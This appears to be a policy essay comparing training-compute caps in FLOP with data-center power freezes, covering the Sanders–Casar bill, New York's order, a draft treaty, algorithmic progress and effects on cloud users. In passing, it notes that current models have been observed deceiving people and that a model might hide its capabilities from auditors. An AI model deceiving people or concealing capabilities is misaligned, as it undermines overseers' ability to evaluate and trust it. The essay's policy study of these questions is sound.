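The first summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act that Sanders and Casar published gave no FLOP figure. The bill would pause work on "advanced" AI, which a more detailed summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026). While it lasted, the pause would work much like a training-compute cap, with a threshold ten times higher than the draft agreement's. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not cover many small and specialized models.

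The permanent ban on superintelligence has no numerical threshold. It would apply to a system that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as only a warning sign. The difference matters because a ban on systems with these characteristics could cover current models, which researchers have already observed deceiving people.

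Both lists are hard to apply because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence in much the same way, as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction, but they connect the definition to their FLOP limits. The agreement treats anyone who trains above a limit without authorization as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what the finished model could do.

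The bill's pause would also need a rule for existing models. Training today's frontier models almost certainly took more than 10^25 FLOP. If "work" on such a system includes post-training, companies would have to stop improving the models they now sell, and might be unable to correct dangerous behavior by retraining them. If "work" excludes post-training, they could use reinforcement learning to keep making those models more capable throughout the pause.

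## Is it better to draw the line in megawatts or in FLOP?

FLOP is the better unit for a law meant to pause frontier training, because it measures the computation used in training. Megawatts show only how much a building could compute, so they are more useful for choosing which buildings to inspect. Either limit would soon have to be lowered. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models within a fixed FLOP limit each year, and a fixed megawatt limit loosens faster because chips improve as well.

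### From 20 megawatts to a training run

Power capacity describes a place, and a FLOP total describes a finished piece of work. To get from one to the other, an official needs to know how fast the chips compute for the electricity they use, what share of their rated speed the work achieves (the utilization) and how long the work lasts:

**FLOP = megawatts × chips per megawatt × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds**

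Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a site at the federal bill's 20-megawatt threshold would hold about 20,000. Each is rated at roughly 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization, the site delivers:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s

The site would pass 10^24 FLOP, the strictest of the proposed caps, in about 35 hours. In 100 days, roughly the length of a large training run, it would reach 7 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for almost 70 runs at that cap.

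None of the corrections below would stretch the 35-hour training run to months. The number of chips is the least certain input. One kilowatt per chip is optimistic, since a server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts before cooling. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, the site would hold about 13,000 H100s and the run would take 52 hours. The utilization figure is more certain. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, and Scher and colleagues assume 50% when estimating the cost of training on newer chips. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly double an H100's speed and cut the run from 35 hours to 17.

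To make a run of 10^24 FLOP take at least 100 days, legislators would have to limit sites to about 0.3 megawatts. For the caps at 10^27 FLOP, the limit would be about 290 megawatts. A 20-megawatt threshold is therefore far too loose to replace a cap at 10^24 FLOP and much too strict to replace one at 10^27 FLOP.

A huge site can also stay within a training-compute cap. Suppose a company runs a 1,000-megawatt data center only to answer customers' questions. Even at 10% utilization, its million H100s would perform 10^24 operations in under three hours, but none would count toward the cap because none would be used to train a model.

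### Better chips loosen a megawatt limit

Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022. It rates Rubin, its chip for 2026, at about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers. A rack of 72 draws roughly 200 kilowatts, a little over twice as much per chip as an H100 server, so a site with room for 20,000 H100s would hold about 9,000 Rubins. At 40% utilization, the same 20 megawatts would then give:

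| Chips and number format | FLOP/s delivered | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Total in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 8 × 10^18 | 35 hours | 7 × 10^25 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.6 × 10^19 | 17 hours | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10^19 | 19 hours | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 6.3 × 10^19 | 4 hours | 5.4 × 10^26 |

The gain over four years is less than two-fold with 16-bit numbers and about four-fold with 8-bit numbers. The total in the last row is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. That total is optimistic, because developers may not reach 40% utilization with 8-bit numbers. Still, a site at the threshold could now repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025 in a little over three months. To allow no more computing than 20 megawatts did with 8-bit H100s, Congress would have to lower the threshold to about 5 megawatts.

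The federal bill's ban on upgrades and its use rule would reduce this problem, but New York's order has neither. By the same arithmetic, a site just under the order's 50-megawatt threshold could exceed 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, in about 75 days.

A law could avoid this drift by setting its threshold in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, as the proposed speed limits do. Officials would then have to find out which chips a company planned to install, and check again whenever it replaced them. Megawatts are easier to check because the figure is often already in the permit application.

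### Better methods loosen a FLOP limit

Better chips don't affect a limit in FLOP, because an operation counts the same on any machine. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of the yearly gain. Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from the prices of open models. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold.

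Small experiments give lower figures. Using results from a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts the gain at 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. But holding the data constant leaves out much of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training methods and public text datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

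Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the strictest cap. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in a small run and a lot in a big one, so Patel and Han's results may not carry over to larger runs. That would favor a low cap, because the drift would be slower if developers couldn't train at the sizes where some improvements make a real difference. Text selection may have the opposite effect, though. Patel and Han suspect that it matters more for small models, which have less capacity to spare for low-quality text.

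The size of the yearly gain makes a large difference to how long a cap would last. If the largest training runs now use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, as the long-run trend suggests, this is how long it would take before a run at the cap could produce an equally capable model:

| Yearly gain from better methods | Cap of 10^24 FLOP | Cap of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 18 years | 3 years |
| 1.9-fold | 13 years | 2 years |
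| 3-fold | 7½ years | 15 months |
| 4-fold | 6 years | 1 year |

These extrapolations assume that improvements found at one scale also work at another. Even so, a cap of 10^27 FLOP looks more like a delay of a year or two than a lasting pause, unless somebody keeps lowering it.

A megawatt limit loosens over time because both chips and training methods improve. If chips do 1.4 times as much work per watt each year and methods get three times as much from that work, a site with the same power supply can do the equivalent of about four times as much training each year. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, illustrates both effects. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* estimates that training a model of that level later took 170 times less computation and 414 times less hardware. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A 170-fold reduction brings that below 2 × 10^21, so a project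 that would once have needed the inspectors' approval under the draft agreement would no longer need it.

### The sudden improvement of 2026

All those estimates describe earlier years, and the pace may have changed since. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen material after that stage, so lower is better. OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same sample of its own code.

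Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, fitted a line with one bend to these results (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

A FLOP cap would have stopped OpenAI's progress if it came simply from training with more computation, but much of that progress would have been legal if it came from better methods. The loss figures alone aren't enough to tell which was the case.

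gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks that the bend has a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and Greg Brockman, its president, described the model that ended the drought in about March as two years of research arriving together. The company also had spare computing power by then and could enlarge its runs several times in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, only that it is the explanation to beat. There is also some doubt about the bend itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI's test sample was small.

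gw may well be right, but that would be little comfort to anyone relying on a fixed FLOP limit. If a company can apply two years of research to one model, the limit can go out of date in a single release, even though the average drift looks gentle.

There is separate evidence that AI is speeding up the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes another METR report, on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. The estimate covers capabilities as a whole, but if algorithmic progress alone doubled in speed, a three-fold yearly gain would become nine-fold, and the 7½ years in the table would shrink to less than four.

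### Is training computation still a good sign of danger?

A regulator could correct for drift by lowering the limit on schedule. Some critics object more fundamentally that the amount of computation is a poor guide to risk. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in 2024 that the relationship between the two was too uncertain and changing too quickly for thresholds like those in current law to reduce risk.

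The next year, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, its model of six months earlier, and GPT-5 was better. A limit set between their two totals would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger model. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, post-training had been such a small part of the total that developers could expand it enormously while adding little compute overall, and the returns were huge. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two other OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz concludes from the loss figures that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training and the shift to reasoning models, which work through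 a problem at length before answering.

This objection is strongest against a limit that counts only pretraining. Most of the proposed caps also count reinforcement learning or limit it separately. A small part of the total can't keep growing quickly without becoming a large part, and the count will then reflect it. So FLOP was probably a worse measure than usual from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI expected later GPT models to need more computation than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

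The rest of the objection is still serious. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, think that post-training alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, the draft agreement's limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training matters more than its better-known limit of 10^24 FLOP on training as a whole. A count of training operations also leaves out inference, even though a model that works longer on a question often answers it better.

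The usual argument for compute thresholds does not go far enough to justify a cap. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two AI governance researchers, argued in 2024 that training compute is a good first filter because developers can calculate it before training starts and it is hard to hide or reduce. Regulators can use it to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, then test those models before deciding what to require.

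That is a convincing defense of the thresholds in European and Californian law, where the developer of a harmless model above the line only has to do some paperwork. It is a weaker defense of a cap, under which the developer couldn't train the model at all. Scher and colleagues use one threshold of each kind: 10^22 FLOP triggers further scrutiny, and only 10^24 is normally enough by itself to rule out a training run. A limit that strict is reasonable if the danger is as great as they believe, but someone who thinks the danger is small will see it as a ban on a lot of harmless work.

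### How developers could stay under the line

The easiest way around a megawatt limit is to split a project between two sites. The U.S. Senate bill counts connected sites together, but two 19-megawatt buildings an hour's drive apart would probably count separately. A judge might consider them connected if a fiber cable let them share a training run. Either way, the bill's use rule should cover both buildings if they run AI at scale. New York has no such rule, so a developer could put 49 megawatts in each of several towns.

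An owner might also report a smaller load. The federal bill covers a site if either its maximum rated capacity or its peak load exceeds 20 megawatts. This stops an owner from avoiding coverage by installing 30 megawatts of equipment, using software to hold consumption to 19, and reporting 19. A limit on peak load alone would encourage this, because reducing a chip's power usually reduces its speed by a smaller percentage. But the bill doesn't specify which equipment determines the rating, and an owner would have good reason to leave out any spare transformers and backup generators. The utility's meter also doesn't record electricity that a site generates for itself.

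Under a FLOP limit, developers would be tempted to split training runs instead of sites. The 20-megawatt site in the first calculation could complete a hundred runs in a day and a half, each just small enough not to need approval under the draft agreement. A developer could also leave some of the training out of its declaration or describe it as inference.

Here a megawatt figure gives the people enforcing a cap an upper bound on the computing done. If the owner of that site declares a single run of 10^23 FLOP over 100 days, inspectors know that the chips could have done about 700 times as much, and they can ask for records of the rest. They can use the power meter to estimate how much computing the records should cover, but not to check whether the records are honest.

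### Who should change the number, and how often?

Only Congress could change the 20-megawatt figure in Sanders's bill, by passing another law, which is a poor arrangement for a figure that loses much of its meaning every two years. The annual treaty conference in Miotti's first draft would do better, but at the usual estimate of algorithmic progress, the limit would be three times too loose by each meeting. Scher and colleagues would start with only the United States and China on their agreement's governing council, partly because fewer governments would then have to consent to a change.

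A regulator could also let the limit fall automatically, for instance to a third of its value each year, and require a vote to stop the decline. This would spare officials an annual fight with the industry, though a fixed schedule couldn't keep up with a jump like the one at OpenAI.

Governments can't keep lowering the cap forever, however. If training efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to 10^22 in just over four years to hold capability steady. 16 H100s could finish a training run of that size in a few weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that each reduction increases the number of people who could break the rule and the cost of monitoring them. An adjustable cap would therefore work for only a limited number of years, unless governments also slow the research that makes the reductions necessary, as Scher and colleagues propose.

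The alternative is to limit the result of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested this when he published the loss figures. He proposed that developers agree on limits based on loss "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A limit on loss wouldn't loosen as pretraining methods improved, because the improvement would show up in the measurement.

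It has other weaknesses. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic look closer to the limit. Larsen and colleagues describe an absurd way to cheat, in which a company trains an excellent model that never produces the letter Z. The model's loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, so it would look useless by this measure. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss subtler versions.

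A loss limit also ignores everything after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in response to OpenAI's and praised loss as a research tool, but listed drawbacks to using it as a limit. One, as Lorica recounts, is that it would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which brings its own alignment problems. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated that among openly available reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open frontier. If that held for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a loss limit could at best halve the speed of progress.

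A combination of measures would cover more of these gaps than any single number. Regulators could use site power or chip counts to decide where to send inspectors, a FLOP limit to decide which training runs are illegal, and loss and capability tests to decide when to lower that limit. Larsen and colleagues also favor combining measures, and they want a third party to judge compliance with any limit on loss. Pachocki's proposal doesn't assign anyone that role. A FLOP limit also needs an independent auditor, but checking how much computation a developer used is easier than judging whether a model is hiding what it can do.

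## How would each affect frontier training and ordinary computing?

A construction freeze would slow frontier training only gradually, because developers could move chips they already have from other work into training. Everyone who rents computing power would probably pay more. A training-compute cap, if low enough, would immediately stop the largest training runs and hardly affect most other people. But developers could still run small experiments, which use more of their computing power than the large runs do.

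### What AI developers use their chips for

The final training run, which produces the model that a company releases, takes a fairly small part of the company's computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to final training runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending.

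Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development and $2.7 billion on inference that year. If final training runs were still about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2025, they used about 5% of the company's total computing, while experiments and other research used 45% and inference for customers used 50%.

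The leading developers also used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they had about 6 million of the roughly 16 million running worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest ran smaller developers' models and recommended posts and advertisements on social media, among other jobs. The world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, tripled during 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a more recent estimate of 2.6-fold growth in a year.

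### Moving existing chips into training

**Illustration.** Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents when a freeze begins and can't get any more. It decides to favor training:

| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | 20% | 60% |
| Experiments | 30% | 30% |
| Customers | 50% | 10% |

The company has tripled its training compute without a new building, but its customers have lost four-fifths of the computing that served them. The switch makes up for about nine and a half months of lost growth. Without the freeze, the company would have tripled its training compute in that time while dividing its chips as before, if its stock had grown four-fold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025. The company can't triple its training compute this way again, because giving every chip to large training runs would yield only five times the original amount, or about 14 months'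 worth of growth.

OpenAI's estimated split leaves more room than this. By giving up its experiments, OpenAI could go from 5% to 50%, a ten-fold increase, without taking any chips from its customers. That would replace about 20 months of growth. It would be a bad long-term plan, because a developer needs experiments to learn which training methods are worth a large run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas described them as essential preparation. But a company that had just finished its experiments could do this for a few months.

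Developers would face practical limits in switching inference computing to research. Customers pay for much of this computing, so a company that turned them away would have less money for research. Some inference also runs on machines owned by cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer may be unable to switch those machines to research.

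Developers can also rent chips that other companies own. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A construction freeze wouldn't prevent deals like this unless the law also limited the share of chips that companies could use for training. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI computing at the end of 2025. They could never rent all the rest, but they could double or triple their share before the lack of new buildings stopped their growth. The freeze would therefore at first mostly hurt smaller companies and researchers, who would be outbid for chips.

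### How long before a freeze makes a difference?

The effect of a freeze grows with time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If growth would otherwise have continued at 2.6-fold to 3.3-fold a year, a complete worldwide freeze that also covered upgrades would leave the world after two years with one-eleventh to one-seventh of the AI computing it would have had. Reallocating existing computing could not make up for that for long. A freeze in one country would do less, because companies would move some of the construction abroad, as they did when Singapore paused new data centers in 2019.

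Much also depends on buildings already under construction. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts (1,900 megawatts) of capacity at the end of 2025 and expected to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Large data centers take a year or more to build, so contractors must already be working on a good part of the added capacity. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites a JP Morgan projection that the industry would build 122 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030, which includes many projects that nobody has started.

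The federal bill would stop American projects partway through construction. Most state and local freezes let at least some projects finish, and Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) concludes that those measures won't slow the national momentum behind projects already underway. If a national freeze exempted existing permits, as Montgomery County's does, OpenAI's computing capacity could grow several-fold before the freeze had much effect on it.

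By the end of 2025, manufacturers had also sold about 4 million H100-equivalents that probably weren't running yet. The federal bill would stop American owners from installing these chips as upgrades or exporting them to most countries, while New York's order would let them put the chips into any existing building with enough power and cooling.

### Thousands of small runs under a cap

A training-compute cap limits the size of each run but not the number of runs, and companies can keep adding chips.

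Suppose OpenAI used half of its end-of-2025 chips for research and ran them at 40% of their rated speed. It could then perform about 3 × 10^25 operations a day. Under the strictest proposed cap, that would be enough for 30 training runs a day just below the limit of 10^24 FLOP, or 3,000 a day just below 10^22 FLOP, which wouldn't need approval. Experiments use chips less efficiently than that, but even at half the efficiency, OpenAI could do 1,500 of the smaller runs a day. If it had four times as many chips the next year, it could run four times as many experiments.

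Most of developers' spending on computing goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, because they often need a lot of computing to test whether a new method still works at a larger scale. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would prevent the largest of those tests. But researchers could still find many improvements and save them for when the cap ended, unless governments also restricted the research, as Scher and colleagues propose.

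A cap of 10^27 FLOP may not affect even the largest training runs. The long-run trend suggested that those would reach about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, but Anthropic has since given reason to doubt that. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in early December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the cap, and many had taken considerably less. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning.

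backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, called this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a dangerous training run might fit on chips that nobody was watching. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models, such as Fable, to have used more. Nesov's guess for the first Fable model is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If that is right, it too would have been legal under a cap of 10^27.

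A freeze wouldn't have stopped these models either. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s working at 40% of their rated speed for 100 days, or about a fortieth of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The company could have trained all of these models without another building, though it might have had fewer chips left for the experiments that made such efficient training possible.

### Does the federal freeze cover ordinary cloud computing?

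Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, argues in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that Sanders's bill covers far more than AI. Data centers handle streaming, shopping and banking, and AI was only about a quarter of their workload in 2025. Purser points out that corporate and cloud data centers can also exceed 20 megawatts and have racks of 20 kilowatts or more, and the bill doesn't distinguish them from frontier AI sites.

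Purser is right about the wording, but the hardware rule is narrower than that suggests. Racks of 20 kilowatts and liquid cooling mostly indicate AI equipment, so a cloud company could keep building air-cooled halls for websites and databases.

The objection is stronger for campuses that mix AI servers with ordinary ones, since the AI servers could bring the whole site under the freeze. Cloud companies would have to put their ordinary computing on separate campuses, which is possible but would waste land and power connections they already have.

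A ban on new buildings should be judged by AI's share of the growth in computing, which is surely larger than its share of existing work. Suppose, using invented but not unreasonable numbers, that AI's load has doubled since 2025 while everything else has grown by a tenth, so that AI now makes up 38% of the total and 77% of the growth. Nearly a quarter of new demand would then be unrelated to AI, and a freeze that treated all data centers alike would block it too. This is a stronger argument against New York's order, which has no AI test, than against the federal bill.

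### Cloud prices, hospitals, universities and small developers

Computing power is already scarce. The largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even this wouldn't buy enough computing to meet demand. By May, the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Prices rose even though supply was more than doubling each year, so they would presumably rise much faster if a freeze stopped supply from growing.

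The increase would affect short-term renters first. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company said this computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year deals. With revenue of $17 billion that quarter, Anthropic can absorb such a loss, but a startup that rents 50 chips by the month may not be able to. A freeze would also give developers with long contracts for existing data centers an advantage over later arrivals.

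People who only use AI would see higher prices or tighter limits. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a shortage would make the best models more expensive to access and move everyday users to smaller ones. It also predicts that small models will soon be as good as today's best, so users would lose some expected improvement but might not end up worse off than now. A ban on upgrades would hurt them more, because the newest chips are especially good at running AI agents. Capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in the year when raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

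**A hospital** could still expand an ordinary server room for patient records under the federal bill, but it would pay more for cloud services that read scans or draft notes. A cap would have almost no effect on it. Training its own scan-reading model on eight H100s for a week would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and need no permission even under the strictest draft.

A university with 1,000 H100s would have a harder time under that draft. Its cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP in about seven hours, and the researchers would then need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Under a freeze, they could keep using the cluster as they liked but probably couldn't replace it with a better one.

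**A small developer** might even benefit from a low cap. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which cost between $1 million and $2 million at the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Denain and Wu assume. Many startups could raise that much. Large companies could no longer get ahead by training a bigger model, although they would still have far more chips for experiments and serving customers.

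A cap probably wouldn't make cloud computing much cheaper. Final training runs use so little of the total compute that stopping them would free few chips, which developers would probably use for experiments.

### The best safety argument for each

The best safety argument for a freeze is that growth in computing drives nearly every kind of AI progress, because it allows larger training runs, more experiments and more AI agents working on research. A freeze limits total computing power, so a developer gains nothing by splitting a run into pieces or describing training as something else. It also slows the search for better algorithms, which a cap alone would barely affect. This matters more as companies get closer to automating their research, even if limiting inference has no other safety benefits.

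Opponents of the federal bill have made much the same point. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier wrote, as a criticism, that "pausing data centers is pausing AI." This is an exaggeration, because developers can keep inventing methods and training new models on the chips they have. But they would have to choose between uses of those chips that they can now expand together, and that would probably slow them a great deal after two or three years.

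The best argument for a cap is that it spares nearly everyone. If the main danger comes from new models that are more capable than any before, governments need to restrict only the few companies that can train them. Hospitals, online shops and most of the people who use chatbots can carry on as before.

How well a compute cap works depends on where it is set. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would inconvenience almost nobody, and it now seems that even Anthropic could work within it. A cap of 10^24 would stop frontier training at its present scale, but university laboratories would face inspections under its lower thresholds. The 10^25 FLOP limit in Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act looks better targeted than either for now. The university's 1,000 H100s would need more than nine months to reach it, while OpenAI could do so in a few hours.

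## Would limiting inference make AI safer?

Limiting the inference AI companies use for their own research would probably make AI safer, because it would slow the development of more capable models. Limiting customers' inference would do much less for safety, and the public would notice it far more. A construction freeze can't limit only research inference, so much of what it restricts beyond training would burden the public with little safety benefit.

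### More computation per question

In September 2024, OpenAI tested how much o1, an early reasoning model, gained from working longer on questions from AIME, a high school mathematics competition. According to *Scaling inference*, a post on LessWrong, each ten-fold increase in the computation o1 used to answer questions raised its accuracy by about the same amount.

Extra inference can also substitute for extra training. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) cites an estimate that using ten times as much computation on a task helps about as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP matches one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times as much inference. A developer could then comply with the strictest proposed cap and still match a model at the limit of the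 loosest. At the less favorable end of the estimate, the same increase in inference would match a model trained with only about 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

A training-compute cap doesn't limit inference, which is a real weakness, but a construction freeze wouldn't fix it. If an ordinary answer takes about 10^14 FLOP, one with 10,000 times the computation takes 10^18, which 16 H100s could do in about a minute at full rated speed. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon needs only a few excellent answers. The chip shortage caused by a freeze would only stop companies from using that much computation on everybody's questions. Halving the computation for every question would be like cutting pretraining by an estimated 28% to 50%, a modest gain in safety.

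Less inference might hurt attackers more than defenders, at least in computer security. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares how AI agents perform on attack and defense tasks at different budgets. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, agents succeeded more often with larger budgets. The researchers checked which completed attempts would still have succeeded with less money, so the model and the attempt were the same at every budget. On BOTS v1, in which agents search security logs for traces of an attack, more spending didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other models, and agents often spent the extra money on more searches after missing the crucial clue.

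Two benchmarks are weak evidence, though. Finding and fixing flaws before an attack also differs from reading logs afterwards. The defender has to search everything, because an attacker needs only one way in.

### Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference

In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts at problems. This is inference, and it usually takes up most of the training time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90% of each training step. Its own test found 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with long chains of reasoning. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% for attempts of up to 16,000 tokens and predicts a larger share for agents, whose attempts are longer.

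*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives an unusually complete account of the computing time used in a small project to train models in Cantonese. In the main stage of reinforcement learning, generating the models' attempts took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. Reinforcement learning used 1,697 GPU-hours, about five times as many as all the project's other training stages combined.

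These are shares of time, and the shares of FLOP are much lower. Learning from an attempt takes about three times as many operations as writing it, so if the model learns from every attempt, writing accounts for only a quarter of the total. Writing takes so long because chips produce one token at a time and spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. A construction freeze makes chip time scarce, so it would limit reinforcement learning more than one would expect from the FLOP count.

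But reinforcement learning is a weak reason to limit inference in general. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues seems to count the model's attempts during reinforcement learning as part of a training run, so the agreement's post-training limit already applies to them. A government worried about reinforcement learning could limit it without limiting chatbots.

The gap in the draft is inference that prepares for training without counting as training. Ord describes a cycle in which a model works on problems for a long time, developers train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and the new model then works for a long time on harder problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Within 36 hours it overtook the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that program 100 games to zero. In October 2025, Ord knew of no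 laboratory that had made the cycle work for language models, and thought it might stall after a few rounds. If it works, most of the computation could be in the long answers, which a training-compute cap wouldn't count but a construction freeze would restrict.

### Agents that do AI research

Automated research is a better reason to limit inference. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few. A model that could automate AI research could therefore improve algorithms rapidly through inference alone. Those improvements would reduce the computation needed to train a dangerous model, which would also undermine a training-compute cap.

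Agents already do part of this work. IFP, a think tank in Washington, reviewed the evidence after the employees' letter of July 2026. The length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, was doubling about every seven months. In a test on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. In a simple forecast, METR predicted that AI would do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expected full automation by 2028.

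AI companies are also spending more on this inference. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has risen sharply.

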